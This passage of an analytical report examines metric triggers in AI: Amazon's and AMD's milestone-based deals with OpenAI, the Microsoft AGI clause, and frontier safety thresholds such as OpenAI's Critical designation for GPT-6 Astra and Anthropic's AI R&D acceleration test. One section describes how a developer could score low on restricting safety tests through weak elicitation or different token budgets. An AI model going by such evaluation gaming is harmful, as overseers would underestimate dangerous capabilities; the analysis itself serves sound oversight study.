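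Uber's costs also rose quickly after it ranked staff by their use of AI tools. *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (Angelo, 2026) cites reports that the company's budget for AI coding tools was gone by about the end of April. Andrew Macdonald, Uber's chief operating officer, said it was hard to connect the rise in use with more useful features for customers. Employees could exhaust the budget without cheating, just by doing what the ranking encouraged, and leave the company unsure what it had gained.

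In June, *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' use of AI to limit costs. But in August, Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said the company had reduced its costs without restricting access. *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that Uber had quadrupled the number of employees using the most advanced tools while lowering its cost per token. Naga didn't say whether Uber was using more or less computing overall.

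Cost per token is a ratio too, and it can fall while the total bill rises. Rogelberg also cites the consultancy Bain & Company, which found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while consumption grew by 450%. At those rates, a company with a target based on cost per token would have recorded a 50% improvement while its spending on tokens rose to 2.75 times its earlier level.

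## Contracts that release money or chips at a milestone

Several of the largest deals in AI now contain metric triggers, which release money, shares or legal rights when someone reaches a milestone. A company can abandon a target it set for itself at any time, but if it has signed a contract, the other party can take it to court.

### Why investors pay in tranches

A tranche is one instalment of an investment, paid when its condition is met. Paying in tranches puts less of the investor's money at risk before there are results.

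Suppose a project needs $15 million now and $35 million next year. It has a 40% chance of succeeding and being worth $100 million, and a 60% chance of being worth nothing. An investor who pays all $50 million at the start loses $10 million on average. Suppose instead that the second instalment depends on a milestone that the project will reach only if it is going to succeed. The investor then gains $11 million on average, because it keeps the $35 million in the 60% of cases where the project fails.

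Real milestones are less reliable. Let p be the chance of success, V the value of a successful project, I₁ and I₂ the two instalments, and f the chance that a failing project meets the milestone anyway. If a successful project always meets it,

average gain = pV − I₁ − I₂[p + (1 − p)f]

With f at 25%, the average gain falls to about $5.8 million. If f is above about 52%, the investor loses money on average even with tranches. If every failing project can meet the milestone, the investor again loses an average of $10 million, and splitting the investment has only delayed part of the payment.

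A very strict milestone has the opposite problem, since a sound project may miss it and run out of money. An investor can guard against this by keeping the right to pay anyway.

An obligation to pay at a milestone is mainly useful to the company receiving the money, which can sign long contracts for chips and data centres if it knows that funding will follow. An investor that only wanted to limit its risk would prefer an option, which it could decline if it learned of problems that the milestone didn't measure. The investor may accept the obligation in return for something else, such as gaining a large customer.

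### Three routes to Amazon's $35 billion

Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, beginning with $15 billion. Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), a letter agreement dated 27 February, sets the terms for the rest. It covers 50,895,254 preferred shares at about $687.69 each, for a total of $34,999,999,447.98. This commitment equaled about a quarter of the $143 billion in cash and marketable securities that Amazon (2026) reported holding at the end of March.

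Three routes lead to a purchase.

| Route | What starts it | When Amazon pays | How much it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's choice | Amazon gives written notice; an email is enough | On the 6th business day after the notice, though OpenAI may delay by up to 20 more for regulatory reasons | Any part of the remaining shares |
| "Mandatory Funding Event" | An undisclosed event, which OpenAI must report within 2 business days | 5 business days after Amazon receives the notice | All the remaining shares |
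| Planned stock-market listing | OpenAI gives notice at least 6 weeks before the listing it expects | 4 weeks after the notice or 5 business days after OpenAI publicly files for the listing, whichever is later | All the remaining shares |

The published letter omits the definition of a Mandatory Funding Event. If the event had occurred on Monday 1 June, OpenAI would have had to notify Amazon by Wednesday 3 June, and Amazon would have had to pay by 10 June. A late notice delays the payment by the same number of days but doesn't cancel the obligation.

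OpenAI therefore both reports the milestone and receives the money. The public text doesn't mention an outside auditor or give Amazon time to test the claim. The redacted definition may do either, or it may describe a milestone that needs no test.

The listing route can release the money before OpenAI has listed. If OpenAI gives notice six weeks before the expected listing date and files publicly soon afterwards, Amazon pays about two weeks before that date. None of the unredacted clauses requires OpenAI to return the money if it then cancels the listing.

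OpenAI could also list its shares without having become more valuable. Amazon's price is fixed, so if the shares began trading 30% below it, Amazon would have paid $35 billion for shares worth $24.5 billion, before any adjustment the share terms allow.

### Conditions that can hold up the payment

Even after a trigger, Amazon has to buy only if a list of closing conditions is met. They form an all-must-pass rule. The main ones in the public text are that:

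- OpenAI's warranties, which are its factual statements about itself, are still accurate enough to meet the agreed standards
- OpenAI has kept its promises under the agreements in all material respects
- the required regulatory approvals are in place, and no law or court order forbids the purchase
- OpenAI has not signed an agreement to sell itself
- OpenAI is not in bankruptcy or a similar process.

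OpenAI's chief executive or chief financial officer must also sign a certificate confirming that the warranties are accurate and that OpenAI has kept its promises. The published terms don't require any officer to certify that OpenAI reached the milestone.

Two more conditions are redacted, one about the companies' commercial agreements and the other about a "Specified Event". The event appears to work as a restricting trigger, since payment can be deferred while it continues. OpenAI must report such an event within two business days of its senior management learning of it. Readers of the public version can't tell whether the event is a lawsuit, a technical failure or something else.

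Amazon may waive the conditions that protect it, so it could choose to pay even if, say, one of OpenAI's warranties turned out to be wrong. None of the conditions in the public text deals directly with the safety of OpenAI's models.

### Enforcement, the cloud deal and the expiry date

If Amazon refused to pay when the conditions were met, OpenAI could ask a Delaware court to order the purchase. Both companies gave up the right to argue that such an order would be an inappropriate remedy, and the right to a jury trial. Except in cases of deliberate wrongdoing, neither could recover more than the unpaid part of the commitment. The buyer is an Amazon subsidiary, and Amazon guarantees its obligations.

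The obligation to invest also ends if either company validly terminates a joint collaboration agreement that the two signed on the same day. GeekWire points out that the agreement isn't public, so outsiders don't know what would allow a termination.

In a separate deal, OpenAI expanded its $38 billion commitment to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, by $100 billion over eight years. OpenAI also agreed to use 2 gigawatts of capacity based on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. According to Amazon's quarterly report, the expanded deal includes obligations about how well the chips perform, so Amazon also has targets to meet.

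The additional cloud spending averages $12.5 billion a year. If OpenAI used the whole $35 billion for it, the money would last almost three years and return to Amazon as revenue. Amazon would still have to pay for the chips, buildings and electricity, but the revenue gives it a reason to welcome a payment that an ordinary investor might prefer to delay.

The commitment expires on 31 December 2028, and Amazon would owe nothing if OpenAI reached the milestone after that. It could expire earlier, 12 months after a listing, if a Specified Event began before the listing and still hadn't ended.

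### Why the payment does not prove that OpenAI met a milestone

Amazon had paid the full amount by the end of July 2026. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* describes Amazon's 31 July filing, which reported purchases of $13.7 billion in the second quarter and $21.3 billion after 30 June. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon gave no reason for paying.

Amazon could buy shares whenever it wanted, so its payments don't show that OpenAI had met the milestone. A Mandatory Funding Event requires Amazon to buy all the remaining shares, but it bought only about 39% of them in the second quarter, which suggests that OpenAI hadn't met the milestone by then. There are other possible explanations, because the letter allows a partial purchase when the law permits only part of it, and the redacted words after the obligation to buy all the shares may limit that obligation. In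 July Amazon bought all the shares that were left, which it could have done by choice or because OpenAI had met the milestone without disclosing it.

The Financial Times reported that Amazon had paid although neither condition had been met. Summaries of its article describe the technical condition differently. *消息称亚马逊已完成对OpenAI的500亿美元注资* (2026), from the Chinese news site 环球网, refers to a major breakthrough in AI technology, while *Amazon*, from the Greek news site LiFO, mentions the launch of an innovative product. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) calls it a technological milestone. Outsiders don't have the definition, so they can't check any of these descriptions.

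PYMNTS's *Amazon’s $50 Billion OpenAI Investment Could Hinge on AGI* is more specific. It relays a story from The Information, published two days before the deal, while the terms were still under negotiation. The story said the later investment could depend on a listing or on OpenAI achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that functions at a human level. Neither company has confirmed the AGI condition.

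Comments by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the day of the announcement don't settle whether the Amazon deal contained an AGI condition. GeekWire reported that he told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," and took this as a sign that there was no such condition. But Altman was talking about deals that stop at AGI, and the reported condition would have made Amazon start paying.

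OpenAI announced that the $35 billion would follow "in the coming months when certain conditions are met". That timetable fits regulatory approvals or the settlement of a legal dispute at least as well as it fits a scientific breakthrough. TechCrunch reports that the Amazon deal clashed with Microsoft's right to host every OpenAI product that customers reach through an API, the interface other software uses to call a model. Microsoft was reportedly considering legal action. Microsoft and OpenAI changed their terms in April, and Amazon made its $13.7 billion purchase in the same quarter. 环球网 says the April changes removed the main obstacle to the investment.

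OpenAI's business results are a less likely explanation. The Next Web cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company had missed several internal revenue and user growth targets. ChatGPT was approaching one billion weekly users in late July, but PYMNTS notes that this was seven months later than OpenAI first projected.

Amazon may have seen little benefit in waiting. OpenAI was expected to list in 2027, and a listing would have forced Amazon to buy the shares at the same price anyway. Paying in 2026 gave OpenAI the money sooner, and OpenAI was about to spend heavily on Amazon's cloud. This is an inference from the terms and timing, and Amazon hasn't confirmed it.

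### Money that follows the delivery of chips

Amazon's financing for Anthropic depends on milestones that Amazon itself has to meet. In its quarterly report, Amazon describes an arrangement, made after March 2026, that lets Anthropic draw up to $20 billion. The limit started at zero and rises as Amazon reaches milestones for delivering computing capacity to Anthropic.

Each delivery makes more money available, but Anthropic decides whether to take it. Amazon receives notes that convert into Anthropic shares in return for any cash, or receives ordinary shares once Anthropic has listed or completed a similar transaction. The limit rises in steps, so a missed delivery holds back only part of the money, whereas in the OpenAI letter a single event releases everything that remains.

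The arrangement also matches the money to Anthropic's costs, which rise as Amazon delivers more capacity because Anthropic has to pay for what it uses. But the release doesn't depend on whether the capacity is worth having. Amazon could deliver every chip on time and release the full $20 billion even if Anthropic's models had stopped improving, although Anthropic might then choose not to draw the money.

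In October 2025, the chip designer AMD gave its customer OpenAI a warrant, or right, to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. The shares vest, or become available to buy, in stages as OpenAI's deployment of AMD chips grows from one gigawatt to six. Vesting also depends on AMD's share price reaching targets that rise to $600, and on OpenAI meeting technical and commercial milestones.

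At $600 a share, all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion, and OpenAI would pay $1.6 million for them. Suppose each of the six gigawatts released an equal number of shares, about 26.7 million. For each additional gigawatt, OpenAI would receive AMD shares worth about $8 billion at a share price of $300, or $16 billion at $600. The warrant works like a discount on AMD's chips that grows as AMD's share price rises.

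Both companies gain from further deployment. AMD sells more chips and can show other customers that a leading laboratory relies on them. OpenAI gets computing power and shares, which it could sell to pay for more chips. Investors who expect those orders may bid up AMD's shares, bringing the price closer to the next target, so the arrangement works partly like a feedback loop. AMD's other shareholders bear the cost of the discount, because each new share reduces their stake in the company. They still gain if the extra business raises AMD's value by enough to outweigh that cost.

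Unlike a simple loop, the warrant has limits. The number of shares is fixed, and the deployment targets end at six gigawatts. The warrant releases a tranche only if OpenAI has deployed enough chips and the share price has met the target for that tranche.

The gigawatt is a convenient but imperfect unit. It measures the electricity the chips draw, which GeekWire describes as a proxy for the scale of computing. If a new chip did the same work with half the power, OpenAI could meet its computing needs with half the gigawatts and earn fewer shares. A trigger based on useful work would avoid this problem, but the companies would have to agree on how to measure it.

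The first tranche vests only once the first gigawatt is in place and OpenAI has met the other conditions. The companies planned to begin that deployment in the second half of 2026, but the start of deliveries would not be enough. Until AMD reports that both requirements have been met, it is safer to treat the tranche as unvested.

### How Microsoft and OpenAI replaced a milestone with a date

Microsoft and OpenAI's earlier agreements relied for years on a milestone that was hard to measure. Microsoft would lose some of its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The clause did not release a payment, but it would have given OpenAI more freedom to sell its technology elsewhere.

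Deciding when OpenAI had achieved AGI was difficult. OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. The Information reported in 2024 that the companies had privately agreed on a financial test, which defined AGI as systems that could generate about $100 billion in profit for OpenAI's earliest investors.

Accountants can measure profit, but profit is a poor measure of intelligence. A narrow product with no competitors might earn $100 billion, while a far more capable system might earn little if rivals sold something similar at a low price. The reported test also required a forecast, which the two companies could dispute, because it concerned what the systems were capable of earning.

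In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified one, so OpenAI could not end the payments on its own. But the panel would still have needed a definition of AGI, and AI researchers disagree on one.

The same negotiations also changed terms unrelated to AGI. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, according to GeekWire.

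The panel never had to rule. In April 2026, the companies agreed on terms that no longer depended on OpenAI's technical progress, and TechCrunch reports that the partnership now ends in 2032. A fixed date requires no measurement, and neither side can bring it forward by changing a test. The drawback is that the date would stay the same even if OpenAI built a far more powerful system in 2027.

### Who measures, who checks and what can be undone

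The table compares the Amazon commitment and the AMD warrant with the AGI clause as it stood after October 2025.

| | Amazon's commitment to OpenAI | AMD's warrant for OpenAI | Microsoft–OpenAI AGI clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who measures | OpenAI reports the undisclosed event | The stock market sets the share price; deployment and technical progress depend on the companies' own records | OpenAI declares AGI |
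| Who verifies | No outside verifier in the public text; a court could settle a dispute | Anyone can check the share price, but not the technical milestones | An independent expert panel |
| What is public | Price, deadlines, expiry date and some conditions, but not the milestone | Number of shares, range of gigawatts and highest price target, but not the full technical milestones | The role of the panel; the profit test is known only from press reports |
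| Can the step be undone? | Amazon can't demand its money back because OpenAI later disappoints | A later fall in AMD's share price wouldn't take back vested shares | The companies replaced the clause before anyone used it |

Of these measures, outsiders can directly check only AMD's share price, which is also the one most affected by investors' mood. The milestones closest to technical progress are the hardest to check. Amazon and OpenAI may have good commercial reasons for keeping theirs secret, since competitors would learn from a published milestone what OpenAI expects to build. But the secrecy also prevents other investors from knowing whether a payment reflects progress.

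Amazon can recover money only by selling its shares, and it may have to wait. 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, a Chinese report on the July filing, notes that Amazon's preferred shares will convert into ordinary shares if OpenAI lists. Amazon then expects a lock-up, during which existing shareholders may not sell. A later sale would transfer the investment to someone else but would not take any money out of OpenAI, which may already have spent it on chips and training.

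## Safety thresholds that restrict, and how they can also release

The milestones in the Amazon and AMD deals release resources when something goes well. The thresholds in AI developers' safety policies are restrictive, because a model that can do something dangerous needs stronger safeguards. But these thresholds can also release a model, if it is cleared for launch because it stays below them or because the safeguards are already in place when it reaches them.

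### How a capability threshold works

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take the same basic steps. Each company describes an ability that could lead to severe harm, tests its models for that ability and decides which safeguards are needed if a model has it. Some safeguards protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, and others stop users from getting dangerous help.

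For example, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a "critical capability level" for cyberattacks. A model reaches this level if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm "at severe scale". Google DeepMind also sets an alert threshold, meant to warn staff if a model may reach the critical level before its next full assessment. When a model reaches this threshold, staff judge how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed. They may add safeguards, or reset the alert threshold if they think the danger is still distant.

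The definition of the critical level contains no test score, so people have to decide what the results mean. Anthropic originally relied more on fixed tests. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company replaced them in October 2024 with a general requirement to show that a model was far enough from each threshold, because its most accurate tests were changing too often for the board to approve them in advance. Under the earlier policy, a model's ability to copy itself and operate on its own had automatically triggered stronger safeguards. Under the new one, it led to more testing and faster preparation of those safeguards.

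### What the wording permits

The table compares the wording of four policies. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is no longer in force, but it states the permission to deploy most plainly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still described it in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

| Policy | Model below the threshold | Model that reaches the threshold |
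|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk" | External launch only after a governance body accepts the remaining risk |
| Anthropic, 2025 | "We may deploy or store a model" if it is far enough below | The same permission, once the safeguards and a follow-up assessment are complete |
| Anthropic, 2026 | A named officer approves relevant launches | The same officer approves relevant launches |
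| OpenAI, 2025 | The limit on deployment doesn't apply | No deployment "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized" |

None of these rules obliges a company to launch a model, so none makes deployment fully automatic. Those that say "may" only permit a launch. Google DeepMind's rule, which uses the word "deemed", comes closest to automatic release, because a model below every level needs no further decision about severe risk. Commercial staff will usually want to launch a finished model, and a low score removes one of the main reasons to stop them.

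When a model reaches a threshold, all three companies leave the decision to people. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. A critique, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the framework's new lower levels for significant risks but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

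If a test wrongly places a model below the threshold, the people who review models above the threshold may never see it. Suppose a company adds safeguards when a model completes at least 50% of a set of dangerous tasks, and a model's true rate is 54%. On a test of 100 tasks, the model has about an 18% chance of scoring below 50%. If the testers use a weak prompt that lowers the model's expected score by 8 points, the chance rises to about 76%. To reduce this risk, safety testers try to draw out a model's full ability, and the Carnegie Endowment recommended a buffer below the dangerous level.

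### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI's framework has two levels. At the High level, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model. At the Critical level, it must also have them during development, whether or not it plans a launch. For example, a model would be Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

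On 7 August 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level, and it began a limited release two days later. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to Astra's full cyber capabilities.

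The August pause was cautious, as a restricting trigger is meant to be, because OpenAI acted when it could not rule out the danger, before it had proof. The Critical designation set conditions for Astra's release but did not prevent it, and the release began 27 days after the first warning. The two-day gap in September suggests that OpenAI had largely settled the safeguards before it announced the designation.

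The release therefore depended on OpenAI's judgement that its safeguards were sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, had argued that the sections on safeguards generally don't say how certain the company must be that the safeguards work. Without such a standard, outsiders can check whether OpenAI took the required steps, but they can't tell from the rule whether Astra should have passed.

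### Anthropic's twofold test

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI research itself. If models help to build better models, progress could feed on itself and bring other dangerous abilities sooner than expected. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers it met if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which requires that:

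- Anthropic observes or expects twice the baseline rate of progress
- the doubling holds against both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three model generations
- automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or compute
- continuing the trend would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

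Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in the baseline year, for a combined ninefold gain. At twice the rate, the gain in one year would be 81-fold (9 × 9), because successive years' gains multiply. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that the test is not whether researchers' productivity doubles, since doubling productivity does not necessarily double progress.

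To estimate the rate, Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results on one scale. An analyst chooses a date, fits one line to the scores before it and another to those after it, and divides the slopes:

acceleration = points per year after the date ÷ points per year before it

The date chosen for the break can decide the result. After Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, placing the break at Claude Opus 4.5 gave growth of 15.5 points a year before the break and 28.8 after it, a ratio of 1.86. Placing it at Opus 4.6 gave 15.7 and 67.4, a ratio of about 4.3. Only the second ratio exceeds 2, and it relies on a gain made over two months.

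METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. Its main estimate, published on 5 November, was that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

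The ratio alone doesn't show why progress accelerated. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If that means 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, progress without AI's contribution would be about 1.18 times as fast as before. However, Lorica notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on those may not carry over to more complex work.

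### From "not reached" to "met"

In July, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 did not show the acceleration required to meet the threshold. Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than twofold, and in September Anthropic still considered the threshold unmet. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, cites an estimate of at least 1.5 from the September system card, the safety document for a new model.

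In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a ratio of 1.97 from figures in the private version. The measurement was too uncertain to reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

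On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had said in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic act on an expected doubling.

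Acting on a forecast has a clear advantage over waiting for benchmarks, which show an acceleration only after researchers have done the work that caused it. Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had missed such an acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Zinner, the redacted evidence included forecasts for future models. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

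### What the threshold makes Anthropic do

The threshold doesn't require an automatic pause, so Anthropic could continue training while it carries out its substantial duties. It plans to complete ambitious security projects, log all critical AI-development activity and use AI to search the logs for threats. It also plans to test its models' behaviour systematically, make stronger internal attempts to defeat its safeguards and report on all this work, with at least one outside reviewer.

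According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met one of its goals for internal attacks on its safeguards on 6 October, ahead of a January 2027 target. The goal was to find at least as many serious weaknesses as outside participants in its reward programme did, using its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as the test.

Anthropic then went beyond these plans. Reuters reports in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* that chief executive Dario Amodei announced a 14-day waiting period on 30 November. Anthropic will not use a new frontier model to improve future models until the period ends. It also delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, to January, and said it would wait longer if its safety work was unsatisfactory.

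Amodei had recommended a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. If a new generation of models takes six months, 14 days would lengthen the cycle by about 8%, while 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by a third to a half. Amodei said the training delay was a voluntary precaution, not a response to an incident. The threshold may have influenced these decisions, but management chose both measures and how long they would last.

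### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's first policy had a stronger restricting trigger. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped this unconditional pledge in February 2026.

Anthropic argued that one company's pause could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and those that stopped could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It also thought that listing required controls for future models was too rigid, because it couldn't know years ahead which ones would be needed.

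The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. First, it must delay development and deployment if it has, or is about to have, a model past the research-automation threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. This delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if all competitors near that threshold can make a strong safety case, Anthropic must delay as needed to match their precautions. Neither commitment requires Anthropic to delay if a competitor is close behind and cannot make such a case.

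A delay can also end Anthropic's obligation to delay. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and waits four months for better safeguards. If its rival keeps working, the lead falls to two months, which Anthropic might no longer consider significant. The policy would then let it continue even if the safeguards weren't ready.

Semafor described the February change as an easing of safety restrictions to avoid slowing development. The main criticism is that a pledge to pause matters most when rivals are racing ahead, and the new pledge no longer applies then. Defenders can reply that Anthropic could always have rewritten its policy in such a race, and that stating the condition in advance is more honest. Anthropic says it remains free to pause whenever it chooses, as it did with its next model's training. But that freedom gives other companies less reason than a pledge would to expect a pause,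 and so less reason to agree to one.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also take their rivals' conduct into account. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in Fortune (2025), lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says any such change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind may count a deployment as adding less risk if a similar public model already has few protections. One careless release could therefore make weaker safeguards easier to justify elsewhere, and each later release could do the same. Anthropic's policy requires both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the risk report if such a comparison plays a major role in a decision to proceed.

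### Training compute as a first filter

Governments have used a simpler measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer may argue that its model isn't capable enough to pose systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing it. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

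As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the European threshold but only 12% of the one in the US order. Both thresholds are closer to review triggers than to bans, since neither forbids a model.

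Training compute is a practical filter because developers know it early, regulators can check it and poor prompting cannot lower it. Most small developers fall below the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, since reaching it would take 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips about a month at 40% of their peak speed.

The main objection to a compute threshold is that dangerous models can fall below it. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as in Anthropic's example, an ability that takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations today will take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 4.4 × 10²⁴ the year after. A developer could then build an equally capable model without reaching the European threshold. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but a lower threshold would also cover more harmless models.

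Compute used while a model is working doesn't count towards the training total either. AISI's cybersecurity tests showed that a larger token limit can greatly lengthen a model's time horizon without further training. METR similarly found that capabilities at Anthropic grew faster even though the growth of training compute had not sped up. A training-compute threshold can identify large projects, but it can't measure how quickly they are becoming more capable.

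### Who gains from a high or low score

A developer benefits from scoring low on a test that triggers restrictions, because it can avoid the cost of safeguards and launch sooner, and from scoring high on a test that releases compute or money. If it runs both tests itself, it can pursue both results with the same model by setting a different token budget and number of attempts for each test.

Some documented lapses favoured the developer. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its dangerous-capability tests did not use basic methods for drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. Omitting these methods tends to lower scores. Anthropic judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low, and its disclosure suggests that the omissions were unintentional.

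A developer can also rewrite the standard it has to meet, without any change in the score. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded more kinds of insider threat from its stricter security standard, eight days before it first applied that standard to a model. In July 2026, it revised the acceleration test so that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. The new wording took effect a week before the date covered by the August risk report. Anthropic gave technical reasons for both changes, and the timing doesn't prove that it wanted easier standards.

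However, two decisions count against the idea that developers always try to stay below a restricting threshold. OpenAI restricted work on Astra before it was sure that the model was Critical, and Anthropic declared its threshold met even though its newest released model had not met it. But both companies were under public scrutiny and had other reasons to be cautious.

Anthropic's incentives were especially mixed because it announced the result while preparing to sell shares. A doubled rate of progress could bring the company new duties under its safety policy, but it could also help it raise more money by giving investors a reason to buy. The company also had a legal duty to warn those investors about risks.

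None of these episodes proves that a developer deliberately lowered a safety score. The evidence that people inflate metrics for their own benefit is firmer. Some Amazon employees inflated their token counts, though they wanted a better rank, not the release of compute for a model. Comparing a developer's safety tests with its product announcements would help reveal a double standard. If a developer advertises a score obtained with long memory and a large token budget, its safety testers should give the model at least as much of both.

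## Rules that limit automatic escalation

Because developers and their staff often stand to gain from a particular score, an organisation can't rely on honest reporting alone. It can also change the rule so that a score resulting from luck or convenient choices releases fewer resources. Each change usually requires more testing or delays resources for models that deserve them.

### Acting on the lower confidence bound

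Before quadrupling a model's training budget, the laboratory could require the 95% lower confidence bound, the low end of the interval around the score, to reach 80%. A model whose true ability is below 80% would then have less than a 5% chance of passing any one test.

On a 100-question test, a model would need 87 correct answers to pass. The chance that the model with 76% accuracy passes falls from 21% to about 0.5%, and its chance of passing at least once in ten separate tests falls from about 90% to 5%.

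The stricter test also fails more good models. A model with a true ability of 85% would pass the original test 93% of the time but the stricter one only 35%. With 400 questions, the requirement falls to 334 correct answers, or 83.5%, and the same model would pass about 82% of the time.

If the interval straddles the threshold, the evidence doesn't settle the matter. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026) handles this with a decision rule, sealed in advance, that can return "inconclusive" as well as "supported" or "refuted". *EnterpriseVal* calls for more samples when an interval straddles both of its thresholds, and estimates how many a test needs:

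n ≥ z²p(1 − p) / δ²

Here p is the expected pass rate, δ is the gap between the two thresholds and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p at 85% and a 5-point gap, n is about 196. Halving the gap quadruples n to about 784.

*When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) points out that a rule which never releases anything is perfectly safe but has no value. The paper also proves that if a rule releases at most 5% of bad outputs, the share of good outputs it releases can't exceed 5% plus the statistical distance between the evidence for good and bad outputs. If that distance is 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, no rule can release more than 35% of the good outputs. With the same 5% cap on bad outputs, only more informative evidence can raise that limit.

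A confidence bound also covers only sampling error, so it can't show that an evaluation predicts what users will experience. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) proposes a rule that ships a change if its evaluation results predict a benefit confidently enough, drops it if they predict the opposite, and otherwise runs an A/B test. The paper constructs an example with two classes of change. Within each class the evaluation scores are uninformative, but they look highly predictive when the classes are combined. A rule fitted to the combined data to keep false releases to 5% produces 10.6% in the weaker class. A company using the rule wouldn't notice, because it A/B tests only the uncertain changes. To detect the errors, it would have to audit some of the changes it shipped on evaluation results alone.

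### Spending an error budget across several looks

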